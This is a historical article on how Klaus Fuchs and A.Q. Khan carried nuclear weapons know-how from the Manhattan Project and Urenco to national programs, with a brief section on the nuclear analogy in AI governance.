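# Scientists who carried weapons know-how from shared programs to national ones

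## What a shared weapons program is and how knowledge leaves one

Several countries built nuclear weapons with help from people who had learned the work in a project shared by more than one country. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had taken refuge in Britain, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. While there, he passed documents about the bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested its own in 1949. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. In 1975 he left for Pakistan with designs for Urenco's enrichment machines, which Pakistan later used to make uranium for bombs.

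A shared program is a research or production project whose staff or owners come from more than one country. Two examples are Urenco and the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, which included Los Alamos. A carrier is a person who takes know-how, lawfully or not, from a shared program to another country's program, called the receiving program. The receiving program mostly gains time. The time saved is the gap between the date it succeeded and the date it would have succeeded without the carrier. Nobody can observe the second date, so every figure for time saved is an estimate.

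### Why the material is the hard part

A nuclear weapon draws its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms in a chain reaction. The two materials that matter for it are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Uranium-235 occurs in nature, but plutonium-239 essentially does not, according to *Fissile Material Basics* by the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research.

Uranium-235 and plutonium are both hard to get. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier but chemically the same, so no ordinary chemical process separates them. A plant has to sort the atoms by weight, a process called enrichment. Making plutonium requires a nuclear reactor, which turns some of the uranium-238 in its fuel into plutonium, and a chemical plant to extract it from the intensely radioactive fuel.

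The Manhattan Project had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, according to the table of sites in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein uses the same figures to show that 63 per cent went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the enrichment plants stood; 21 per cent to Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium; and 4 per cent to Los Alamos. He suggests that the bomb was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of science. He explains Germany's wartime failure the same way, saying that its physicists were not so far behind in understanding but that the country never came near to building the factories.

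A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a uranium gas very fast inside a cylinder. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, move to the wall while the lighter ones collect near the centre. The machine draws off a stream with slightly more uranium-235 and feeds it to the next cylinder. One centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so a plant connects them in long lines called cascades. The Manhattan Project considered centrifuges and chose other methods, but centrifuges later appealed to governments that wanted to enrich uranium secretly. Jack Boureston writes in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that a cascade needs far less electricity than the older methods and is easier to conceal. An operator can also configure a cascade for different purposes. The same kind of machine can produce uranium for reactor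 fuel or for bombs, depending on how far the operator enriches it.

Money is only a rough guide to difficulty. The work that took 4 per cent of the spending included a problem that Los Alamos nearly failed to solve. A uranium-235 bomb can work like a gun, firing one piece of the metal into another. The laboratory planned to do the same with plutonium but found that it could not, because plutonium begins to fission by itself before the pieces have fully come together. It turned instead to implosion, in which explosives compress a plutonium core. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, writes that real doubt about the method remained even with the whole laboratory working on it. The Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945 showed that implosion worked.

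An implosion design was scientifically valuable, and someone could write it down and hand it over. Most of the money went into plants that nobody could carry away, though a person could take drawings of the machines inside them.

### The Manhattan Project as a joint effort

Britain started before the United States. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a fairly small mass of pure uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. By July 1941 a government committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible, and Britain set up a project under the cover name Tube Alloys. But it lacked the means to build the plants the project needed (Fakley 1983, *The British Mission*). The British hesitated over a full merger while they were still ahead. By the time they proposed closer cooperation, in August 1942, the US Army had taken over the American work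 and probably no longer thought it needed them, and the flow of information nearly stopped. Officials in London then studied a wholly British program and concluded that it could not affect the outcome of the war in Europe.

In the *Quebec Agreement* of 19 August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool British and American work on the atomic bomb. They said the work would go faster if the two countries combined all their "brains and resources", and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic during the war would be wasteful. When the two sides exchanged progress reports soon afterwards, the British learned that the estimated cost of the American project had already passed a billion dollars. Their own spending for 1943 was about half a million pounds. James Chadwick, the senior British scientist involved, concluded that Britain should give up any idea of a wartime project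 at home and send its people to America.

Canada joined before the merger. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the Manhattan Project* dates its involvement to 1942, when Ottawa agreed to take in British research that was short of resources and within range of German bombers. The joint laboratory in Montreal worked on plutonium and later moved to Chalk River, Ontario, where in September 1945 it started the first reactor to operate outside the United States. Canada also supplied and processed uranium for the Americans, using ore from a mine in the Northwest Territories. The Quebec Agreement created the Combined Policy Committee to supervise the collaboration, with three American members, two British and one Canadian.

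Cost and ore both played a part, and so did talent, though its role is harder to weigh. The British team at Los Alamos eventually numbered 19. Several members were refugees, including Fuchs, Frisch and Peierls (Piccolo, 2023, *Los Alamos and the British Mission*). Six of the team became heads of joint groups. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, often praised the British contribution but added that the United States could have managed without it. If he was right, Britain needed the arrangement much more than the United States did.

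The terms of the collaboration also affected what any carrier could later know. Under the Quebec Agreement, scientists in the two countries who worked on the same section of research were to exchange information fully, but exchanges about the design and operation of large plants required case-by-case arrangements approved by the Committee. At Los Alamos the British joined existing groups. Most of them worked on implosion and bomb assembly, and none joined the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy. A member of the team could therefore leave with detailed knowledge of the bomb but know much less about how to make its fissile material. The two governments also promised not to give information to third parties without each other's consent, but Fuchs passed it to the Soviet Union without the consent of either.

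### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Urenco began as a peacetime commercial project. By the late 1960s Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had each made progress with centrifuges, and all three expected nuclear power to grow rapidly. According to Boureston, Europeans worried that the United States had a near-monopoly on enriched uranium and could leave European reactors without fuel. The three governments signed a treaty at Almelo, in the Netherlands, on 4 March 1970, and it entered into force on 19 July 1971. Her Majesty's Stationery Office published the text that year as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge*. In the preamble the governments mention reactor fuel, European technological cooperation and economic integration.

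The treaty provided for joint industrial enterprises in which each country, or a company it named, could take an equal share. In return, each government gave up the right to exploit centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. The partners founded Urenco Ltd in 1971: British Nuclear Fuels for Britain, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN) for the Netherlands and Uranit for West Germany. A Joint Committee oversaw the companies, with one representative and one vote per country. Its decisions had to be unanimous, and it had to consider any proposal to send the shared information, or equipment developed with it, outside the three countries, so each government could veto such a transfer.

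Urenco was a civil enrichment firm, never a weapons program, and its know-how became weapons know-how only when others used it that way. The three governments undertook that the joint enterprises would not produce weapons-grade uranium for bombs, and that nothing from the collaboration would help a state without nuclear weapons acquire them. This category covered every state that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, including Pakistan. The governments also provided for the protection of classified information after one of them withdrew. But Khan's employer was a subcontractor of the Dutch partner, two steps removed from the governments' committee.

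### Three ways out

Know-how has left shared programs with people in three main ways, and they differ in what the receiving program ends up with.

Fuchs passed documents while he was still employed. A carrier who does this keeps his access, so he can pass on more as the work advances, and he leaves no vacancy for his colleagues to notice. But the receiving program's engineers get only documents, and they cannot work beside him or ask him why a part has a particular shape.

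Khan took designs with him when he left. His access ended then, and anyone who looked could see he had gone, but Pakistan gained both the designs and someone who had spent time among the people who used them.

Other scientists went home lawfully when their shared program or their contract ended, taking what they remembered with them. William Penney of the British team at Los Alamos later led Britain's own nuclear weapons program. He and his colleagues had to rely unusually heavily on memory, because after the war the United States stopped sharing weapons research with foreign countries and, as Piccolo reports, barred the British scientists even from reports they had written. Fakley nevertheless thinks the wartime years made a great difference to what Britain could do alone. Gernot Zippe, a less typical case, built centrifuges as a captive in a Soviet laboratory after the Second World War.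 He left in 1956 and continued the same work in West Germany and the United States. Boureston credits him with the basic designs behind modern centrifuges, so the technology that Khan took out of Europe had come partly from what Zippe remembered of his Soviet work.

A single person can use more than one of these routes. Fuchs returned to Britain after the war and worked on nuclear research there. Dennis observes that the British and Soviet bomb programs thus had the same source, since Fuchs worked for Britain in person and the Soviet Union received his documents.

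### What paper can hold

Having a scientist is different from having his papers because the papers contain only explicit knowledge, which is whatever people can write down, such as drawings, measurements, computer code and recipes. The scientist also has tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain by doing the work and that documents do not convey. A baker can write down the quantities, times and oven temperature for a loaf, but she will have much more trouble describing how the dough feels when it is time to stop kneading. A beginner with a perfect copy of her recipe will probably spoil a few loaves before learning to recognize that feel.

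Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell." Dennis illustrates the idea with the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms. Ernest Lawrence, who invented it, published many papers about it with his group at Berkeley, yet other laboratories often could not build one until they hired one of his students. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work.

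The line between the two kinds of knowledge shifts over time. When biologists first used PCR to copy DNA, each laboratory tended to depend on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers have since built most of that skill into a machine, so a newcomer only needs to learn to use the machine. A lack of tacit knowledge can therefore become less of a barrier even if nobody leaks anything. Dennis expects a weapons program without tacit knowledge to fail more often in its early stages, spend more and take longer, but thinks it might still succeed.

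### Why the cases interest people who study AI

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence are modeled on the Manhattan Project or on CERN, the European physics laboratory. An international AI project would give researchers from several countries access to some of the field's most valuable know-how, and some of them would eventually leave. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. In one of them, from 2022, the philosopher Toby Ord cites the Soviet penetration of the Manhattan Project as evidence that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos. Rival teams would therefore stay close behind, he argues, and the leader would have little time to make its systems safe.

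Critics of the comparison reply that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, that private companies do much of the work, and that software is far harder to detect than a uranium plant. Trained model weights, the numbers that make up a finished AI model, also have no close nuclear counterpart. Anyone who has them can run the model without training it, while someone with a drawing of a centrifuge must still build it before enriching uranium. Hatz grants that the comparison remains contested but defends it, arguing in part that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful.

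## Klaus Fuchs and the documents he passed from inside the Manhattan Project

Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union for about seven years, until early 1949. In that time he worked for the British bomb project, for the Manhattan Project in New York and at Los Alamos, and for Britain's postwar research centre at Harwell. Each post gave him new information to pass to the Soviets. He got security clearance for all of them, although the British police had known since 1934 of a report that he was a communist.

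### From refugee to the British bomb project

Fuchs studied mathematics and physics at Leipzig, moved to Kiel, joined the German Communist Party and campaigned against the Nazis. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Klaus Fuchs*, he fled to England in September 1933, took a doctorate at Bristol and then worked under the physicist Max Born at Edinburgh. He applied for British citizenship in 1939, but war broke out before officials had dealt with it. In 1940 Britain interned him as an enemy alien and shipped him to Canada. Born secured his release, and Fuchs was back in Edinburgh by January 1941. That May Rudolf Peierls invited him to Birmingham to work on the British bomb project.

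Security officials at first barred Peierls from telling Fuchs what the work was about. Peierls recalled replying that Fuchs would be no use to him unless he knew exactly what the group was trying to do, and that there was "no half-way house" (quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*). The officials eventually gave way. The security checks went on for months while Fuchs worked, and some MI5 officers were later horrified that the ministries had not waited, according to *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)* on Coldspur, a historian's blog that draws on MI5 files.

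In the months after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Fuchs offered the Soviets information about the project through Jürgen Kuczynski, an exiled German communist in Britain, who put him in touch with the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* dates the approach to late 1941, a Soviet intelligence document dates his recruitment to August of that year, and Fuchs admitted only to spying from 1942. From 1942 he regularly met Ursula Beurton, a GRU agent, in Banbury, near Oxford, and gave her secret papers. In August 1942 he became a British citizen, and soon afterwards he signed the Official Secrets Act. He later said he thought the Soviets had a right to know about the bomb.

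### What MI5 knew and what it told Washington

In 1934, the German consul in Bristol told the local chief constable that Fuchs had joined the Communist Party and spoken for it in election campaigns. The information came from the Gestapo and was correct. Clement Attlee, the prime minister when Fuchs went to prison, claimed that someone had looked into the report and found no support for it. Reynolds (2003), in *How atom spy slipped security net*, went through the MI5 files when the National Archives opened them and found no evidence that anyone had ever examined the report. One chief constable had thought it might be biased, which was a reasonable suspicion given its source.

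British officials raised questions about Fuchs on at least four occasions. Each time they asked whether he was politically active in Britain, and they cleared him because he was quiet. In 1941 the chief constable of Birmingham relied on Peierls, who vouched for him, and on Fuchs's own assurance that his interest in politics was only "passive". In 1943 Daphne Bosanquet, a security officer, had his mail checked for two weeks and concluded that he could safely stay in his job. By then he had been in contact with the Soviets for more than a year. Her colleague d'Arcy Hughes objected that a man like Fuchs was unlikely to cause trouble but might well be passing on information. Another officer, Major Garrett, thought Fuchs would be safer in America, where he would find it hard to contact communists.

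The British kept these doubts from the Americans. In 1944, when Fuchs was already in the United States, Garrett advised against telling the American authorities about his "proclivities", as Reynolds reports. The British told General Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, that their security service had cleared every member of the mission. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American program in Congress, the US Army accepted this assurance without further inquiry. It never asked the FBI to investigate Fuchs or anyone else on the British team. The FBI could not open an investigation on its own, because in April 1943 it had agreed to leave people connected with the bomb project to military intelligence unless military intelligence asked for help.

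Full disclosure might not have kept Fuchs out of the Manhattan Project. Kassimeris and Price (2023) point out in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* that Britain knowingly cleared many scientists with similar politics during the war because it put winning first. The Americans took similar risks. Rodric Braithwaite, a former British ambassador to Moscow, notes in History Today's *Catching Fuchs* that Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, had many left-wing connections. But the Americans knew about Oppenheimer's connections and could weigh them, whereas they never had that chance with Fuchs and could not have known to keep him away from the most sensitive work.

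The United States continued to rely on British security clearances after the war. When Fuchs visited in November 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, cleared him about two weeks after the British asked, again without requesting an FBI check. The Commission explained in 1950 that it accepted British and Canadian clearances just as those countries accepted American ones.

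### How a theorist saw across the compartments

The Manhattan Project tried to limit what any one person could give away by dividing the work into compartments and telling people only what their own job required. This works fairly well for someone who machines a single component, but badly for a theorist, who needs numbers from the people working on each part of a process or weapon to calculate how the whole will behave.

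Fuchs arrived in New York in late 1943 and joined the group at Columbia University that was developing gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium by pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy counted him as one of only three Britons with complete access to every phase of the Columbia work. The Quebec Agreement restricted exchanges about the design of large plants, but this did little to limit Fuchs, who was helping to work out the theory behind the plant. By 1951 gaseous diffusion was the only production method still in use at Oak Ridge.

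In August 1944 Fuchs moved to Los Alamos and joined Hans Bethe's Theoretical Division. He calculated how much energy the bomb would release, specialized in implosion, and watched the Trinity test. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews 1990) does not rank him among the leading scientists there, but describes him as unusually gifted and industrious, and says he eventually understood both the gun bomb and the implosion bomb completely. He stayed until June 1946, so he also learned about plans for better weapons.

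### What he passed, and when

Fuchs described his deliveries in general terms in a signed statement of January 1950, which appears in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*. He said that at first he meant only to let the Russians know that work on an atomic bomb was under way. They asked for details, and he agreed to supply them. He started mainly with the results of his own research. He thought the worst thing he had done was to explain the principle of the plutonium bomb.

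| Period | Where he worked | What he passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 or 1942 to late 1943 | Birmingham | Research for the British project, mainly his own |
| Late 1943 to August 1944 | New York | The gaseous diffusion process, including written quantitative data |
| August 1944 to June 1946 | Los Alamos | The principle and design of the plutonium implosion bomb, and some information on another way of separating uranium |
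| 1946 to early 1949 | Harwell | British research and early ideas about the hydrogen bomb, with growing selectivity |

Fuchs's contact in America was Harry Gold, a courier he knew only as "Raymond". They met in New York, Boston and Santa Fe, and Gold took papers and spoken information to Soviet officials, including a vice consul in New York. Gold also collected material from David Greenglass, an Army machinist who made moulds for the bomb's explosives at Los Alamos. Using one courier for both sources was convenient for Soviet intelligence but dangerous for the two men, since anyone who caught Gold could find them.

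Fuchs told the Soviets much less about making plutonium than about using it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy saw that his knowledge of bomb materials was mostly about uranium, and its staff expected the Soviets to have a wide gap in their understanding of reactors unless someone else had filled it. They suspected Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked on the Canadian reactor and disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in 1950, but they had no proof that he had passed anything before he left. Alan Nunn May, another British scientist in Canada, did supply information and uranium samples. Greenglass added mechanical details that a theorist might never learn.

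In 1951 the committee listed four people with access who had betrayed atomic secrets, counting Pontecorvo. Decrypted cables and notes from the KGB's archive have since added Ted Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Russell McNutt, who supplied designs of the Oak Ridge plant. John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, historians who worked from the KGB notes, estimate that the spies together took about 10,000 pages of technical material out of the Manhattan Project, enough to cover detailed engineering as well as basic principles. The spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the project's employees, but that small share is less reassuring because access was uneven. Most of the workforce built and ran factories without knowing what they were for, while Fuchs and Hall worked on the bomb itself.

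### Harwell, the cables and the confession

Fuchs returned to Britain in the summer of 1946 and soon headed theoretical physics at Harwell. MI5 looked at him again after Henry Arnold, Harwell's security officer, reported concerns late that year. Michael Serpell, an MI5 officer, argued that Fuchs was no less dangerous for being quiet about his politics. Roger Hollis, a more senior officer who later led the agency, saw nothing to suggest that Fuchs was likely to be a spy. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months from January 1947 but found nothing because, as Kassimeris and Price note, he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet handlers. He later resumed the meetings, although by his own account he was now uneasy and had begun to hold some information back. He made his last delivery in February or March 1949.

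A weakness in Soviet codes finally gave Fuchs away. American and British codebreakers had worked since 1943 on a project called Venona, and by the late 1940s they could read some of the cables that Soviet offices had sent during the war. Several described meetings between Gold and a source code-named REST, a member of the British mission who had handed over a particular scientific paper in June 1944. In late August 1949 the FBI obtained a copy of the paper from the Atomic Energy Commission and found that its author was K. Fuchs. For a time Peierls was the other main suspect, because he too was a German-born physicist who had gone to America with the mission.

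Fuchs's name had turned up earlier, in a notebook belonging to Israel Halperin, a mathematician investigated in Canada's 1946 spy inquiry, and on a list of communists in a captured German document. Attlee told Parliament that Canada had not sent Britain any warning about Fuchs during the inquiry (Hansard, 1950).

MI5 now had a suspect but no evidence it could use. It could not produce the decrypted cables in court without revealing that the codes were broken, and intercepting Fuchs's letters and telephone calls since the summer had yielded nothing. So it sent William Skardon, a former Special Branch policeman, to persuade him to confess. Fuchs had already told the Harwell authorities that his father was taking a post at the University of Leipzig, in communist East Germany, and Skardon used this as a reason to talk with him about his private life. In December 1949 Skardon told Fuchs that MI5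 knew about the spying. Fuchs denied it. Skardon let him believe he might keep his job if he confessed, and on 27 January 1950 Fuchs dictated a statement at the War Office. According to The National Archives' catalogue entry for the case file, the conviction rested on that confession alone.

The trial on 1 March 1950 took an hour and a half. Fuchs pleaded guilty to four charges under the Official Secrets Act, and the judge gave him fourteen years, the maximum. According to *What's the Context?* (2020), an account by the British government's historians, Britain, the United States and Canada suspended talks on atomic cooperation after his arrest. The arrest also caused friction between the British security service and the FBI, which wanted to question him at once about his American contacts. The British delayed this, citing court rules and then the time allowed for an appeal, and FBI agents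 first saw him on 20 May. He identified Gold from photographs. Gold's arrest led investigators to Greenglass, and through him to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Fuchs served nine years and then moved to East Germany, where he became deputy director of a nuclear research institute near Dresden.

### How Soviet managers used the material

Soviet officials were wary of the stolen papers. In 1941 Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, received reports of British and American atomic research. According to Cook in *Radioactive Leak*, he thought the reports were probably a trick to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. He had some reason for suspicion, since a false design with a subtle error could have wasted years of work. Beria took charge of the bomb program in 1945, and its physicists had reason to believe that they would be shot if the first test failed.

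Fuchs's reports became much more valuable once the Soviets could compare them with Hall's account of the implosion design, which he had given to Soviet intelligence independently. It was unlikely that both men had made the same mistakes or that the FBI had planted both accounts.

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the program, read the intelligence himself, but most of the scientists under him did not know it existed. He could steer them towards a promising line of work without telling them why he favoured it, and they still had to do the calculations and measurements. This protected the sources and also tested the information, because a team that did not know the expected answer had no reason to bend its results towards it. The secrecy led to a quarrel in the 1990s, when some retired intelligence officers claimed credit for the Soviet bomb and angry scientists published the secret record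 to show what they had done themselves. According to History Today, the scientists freely admitted that the intelligence had spared them false trails, but said it had left many questions for them to solve.

The information also affected which bomb the Soviet Union built first. A uranium gun bomb is simpler, but it needs a lot of highly enriched uranium, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's good ore. The Soviets could use their poorer ore to produce plutonium in a reactor, which was faster and cheaper than separating enough uranium-235 from it. But a plutonium bomb required implosion, and Fuchs and Hall had both described how the Americans made it work. The leaked design therefore made the Western effort to control uranium much less effective.

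Stalin decided to follow the American approach as closely as possible because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. In August 1945 the US government published an official account of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report, which outlined the methods but left out the sensitive parts. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist, and the spies' documents filled some of the gaps. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a copy of the plutonium bomb that Fuchs had seen explode in New Mexico four years earlier. The historian David Holloway thinks espionage would have mattered even more if Soviet leaders had paid closer attention to it during the war.

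### Whether he helped with the hydrogen bomb

Fuchs almost certainly helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb. Historians disagree about his contribution to its hydrogen bomb, a weapon that gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful. Los Alamos had studied a hydrogen bomb design called the Super since the war, and in April 1946 Edward Teller, its chief advocate, chaired a secret conference to review it, which Fuchs attended. In March 1950, Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman of the Joint Committee, read Fuchs's confession and said that he was "shocked" and that it covered information on the hydrogen bomb (Ashburton Guardian, 1950). Many Americans concluded that Fuchs had given away that secret too.

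Bethe called this version of events nonsense. In a 1952 memorandum, which Hirsch and Mathews obtained in partly declassified form, he explained that the Super did not work. It was supposed to use an atomic bomb to heat one part of a mass of heavy hydrogen, from which the reaction would spread. In 1950 Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that lighting it would take enormous quantities of tritium, a rare and costly form of hydrogen, and that the reaction would probably die out even then. Bethe wrote that every important point of the 1946 program had turned out to be wrong. Teller and Ulam found a workable design, based on compressing the fuel, in 1951, nearly five years after Fuchs had left. Bethe argued that anyone who relied on what Fuchs knew would have failed in the same way.

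Hirsch and Mathews think the Soviets may have learned more from fallout than from Fuchs. Fallout from the first American hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, contained traces from which a good laboratory could tell that the fuel had been strongly compressed. Bethe found this plausible but admitted that he could not prove it. In his memorandum, he was also defending Los Alamos against the charge that it had moved too slowly. He was judging the official American program of 1946 and had no access to Soviet records of what Fuchs had handed over.

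Those records weaken Bethe's case somewhat. In 1946 Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann filed a secret patent for a different way of igniting the Super, which included an early form of the compression idea. Fuchs gave a description of it to his Soviet contact in London in 1948, and the Soviet government ordered more work on hydrogen weapons that year. So he passed on at least one idea that was better than Bethe allowed, along with evidence that the Americans were taking the weapon seriously. But the Soviets did not test a bomb of the Teller-Ulam type until 1955, and it is hard to see why they would have needed seven years if the description had plainly contained the answer. Most likely, it encouraged them to start, but nobody at first recognized the useful part.

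Fuchs's effect on the American program is easier to trace. On 31 January 1950, four days after he confessed, President Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. Six weeks later, after the case had become public, Truman ordered an all-out effort. Hirsch and Mathews are confident that the revelations about Fuchs influenced the second decision. Within months, calculations at Los Alamos had shown that the design could not work.

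## A.Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs he took from Urenco

Unlike Klaus Fuchs, who had official clearance for the work he betrayed, Abdul Qadeer Khan should never have seen most of what he took. His clearance covered only low-level Dutch information about gas centrifuges, but between 1972 and 1975 he also read German designs, took drawings home and got to know the firms that made the parts. Several rules should have stopped him, but most relied on his employer to apply them, and his employer found him useful.

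### The job at FDO

Khan grew up in Bhopal, India, moved to Pakistan at sixteen and came to Europe in 1961. He studied in Berlin, at Delft in the Netherlands and at Leuven in Belgium, where he earned a doctorate in metallurgy in 1971. By then he had a Dutch wife, Henny. In May 1972 he started work in Amsterdam at FDO, an engineering consultancy that did research for UCN, the Dutch partner in Urenco. According to Albright's *Peddling Peril*, a 2010 history of the nuclear black market, the head of FDO's metallurgy department had studied with Khan at Delft and liked him, and Khan's professors recommended him highly.

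The three Urenco governments required their Joint Committee to approve anyone from another country before that person worked with the kind of classified information that FDO handled every day. Britain or West Germany could have vetoed Khan, but his case never went to the Committee. FDO explained that he would do only metallurgical research, and its experts "estimated" that he would see nothing secret enough to require the Committee's approval. Dutch officials who investigated the case in 1979 thought it "highly unlikely" that the Ministry of Economic Affairs, which was responsible for the Dutch centrifuge work, would have approved him.

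The other checks started from the same low estimate. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (1979), a report by the intelligence committee of the Dutch lower house, the ministry usually decided how sensitive a post was, and the BVD, the domestic security service, then vetted the applicant to that level. Khan's post had a low rating, so the BVD made a simple administrative check, which found nothing against him. His supporters at FDO also told UCN's security officers that he had lived in Europe for eleven years and wanted to settle there for good. According to Albright, nobody made sure he applied for Dutch citizenship.

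Accounts of Khan's clearance differ. Albright writes that the ministry's security officer cleared him for low-level Dutch information but not for any British or German information. Nonpro Archive's *Part 1*, a researcher's summary of a British government file on the affair, gives two versions. In one, he was cleared only up to "restricted" and received secret documents through a misunderstanding. In the other, he was cleared up to "secret". The first version fits the Dutch evidence better. In either case, someone should have informed the Joint Committee once Khan's work went beyond metallurgy, and a security officer later had to retire because he had not done so.

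The vetting was also flawed because officials assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see information that would help a country make weapons. The BVD checked whether there was anything against Khan, and in 1972 there may have been nothing to find. The check did not cover what Pakistan might do with a centrifuge. That question became urgent when India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but nobody reviewed Khan's position afterwards.

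### Sixteen days at Almelo

Khan was popular at FDO. He brought his colleagues small presents from his holidays in Pakistan, and he became known as a materials expert for the whole UCN centrifuge project. His colleagues stopped paying attention to what he was cleared to see, and neither FDO nor UCN had an established procedure that required them to check.

FDO had accumulated many German documents by 1974, and Khan was fluent in German and Dutch. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that the partners planned to produce at Almelo, the site of the Dutch enrichment plant. The intelligence committee dates the work to the autumn of 1974. His clearance excluded German information, so the work clearly breached it. FDO gave him the assignment and the staff at Almelo let him in, but neither organisation checked his clearance.

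Khan worked for some of that time in the "brain box", a restricted temporary building beside the factory that held centrifuge designs and manufacturing documents. The staff treated him as a fully accredited member of the team. He could also enter the production area, where someone saw him carrying a writing pad. Translators have to read closely, ask what terms mean and take notes, so Khan could do much of what a spy would do without looking odd.

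Khan also worked at home. Albright reports that he took whole packets of drawings of classified components to his house in Zwanenburg, a suburb of Amsterdam. When FDO needed reports translated from Dutch into English, Khan offered his wife's services, and the company accepted although she had no clearance. *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005), a press release from the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, which had obtained a secret official report of July 1979, says some of these reports were marked "confidential". Khan did not need to smuggle them out because the company had allowed them to leave the building. He later denied sending them to Pakistan.

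In September 1974 Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help, and that December he met Bhutto in Pakistan. Early in 1975 Pakistan started a secret centrifuge program. Khan returned to his job in Amsterdam and reportedly kept sending designs and suppliers' names to S.A. Butt, an official at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium who was in charge of buying equipment. Visitors from Pakistan's embassies in Belgium and France came to his home. He told a colleague he travelled to work with that he knew all the project's secrets and could make a centrifuge himself.

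### The warnings of 1975

The earliest sign came in 1974, when a UCN employee visited suppliers in Germany and Switzerland and found that Khan had been asking them questions. The employee wondered whether FDO had started its own centrifuge project, but did not consider that someone there might be working for another country.

Pakistan's purchases attracted more attention. In August 1975 Butt telephoned Emerson, an American-owned company, about frequency converters, which power a centrifuge and control its speed. He said he worked for Belgo-Nucléaire, a Belgian nuclear firm. Emerson was suspicious because a Dutch company had developed that type of converter for Urenco, and Belgo-Nucléaire had no known use for it. The Dutch company could not explain the inquiry either, and UCN heard about it. That autumn a French firm, Metalimphy, received an order from the Pakistani embassy in Brussels and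 could see that the details came from a particular UCN report. UCN found that Khan appeared to be connected to the order. UCN officials then overheard him asking UCN's suppliers suspicious questions at a nuclear trade fair in Basel.

Frits Veerman, a colleague of Khan's, had also tried to raise the alarm. He was FDO's technical photographer and had passed a security check to work with enrichment equipment. He later told investigators that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's house, and that he had more than once been offered a free ticket to Pakistan. The Dutch interior ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a note on Veerman's complaints about his treatment, accepts that he telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously in 1975. He told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague, and called again when he saw no result. The ministry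 could not establish whether he gave Khan's name.

Accounts differ on when Veerman warned people openly. In 1980 he told the police that he had informed his superiors while Khan still worked at FDO. The official inquiry of 1979 dated his warning to September 1976, nine months after Khan had left. Because of the anonymous calls, the company probably had at least a vague warning in time, but a message to a secretary about an unnamed foreigner was easy to ignore.

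UCN's security officials reported their suspicions about Khan to the Ministry of Economic Affairs. The minister, Ruud Lubbers, decided against an immediate arrest. He said later that he "did not think about proliferation at that very moment", and he seems to have worried mainly that Urenco's secrets would reach its American and Japanese competitors. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work, telling him it was a high priority, and Lubbers ordered the BVD to follow him. Khan became more careful, and the BVD found no clear evidence of spying. On 15 December 1975 he and his family left for Pakistan, supposedly on holiday.

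### Letters from Pakistan

Khan kept seeking information from FDO after he left the company. In January 1976 his wife returned to the Netherlands with a letter for Veerman. In it, Khan asked him to go to FDO on a Saturday, empty Khan's filing cabinet and give her the contents. Khan also asked for the home address of a colleague who knew how to mass-produce centrifuge parts. Veerman refused, but Khan reached the colleague anyway.

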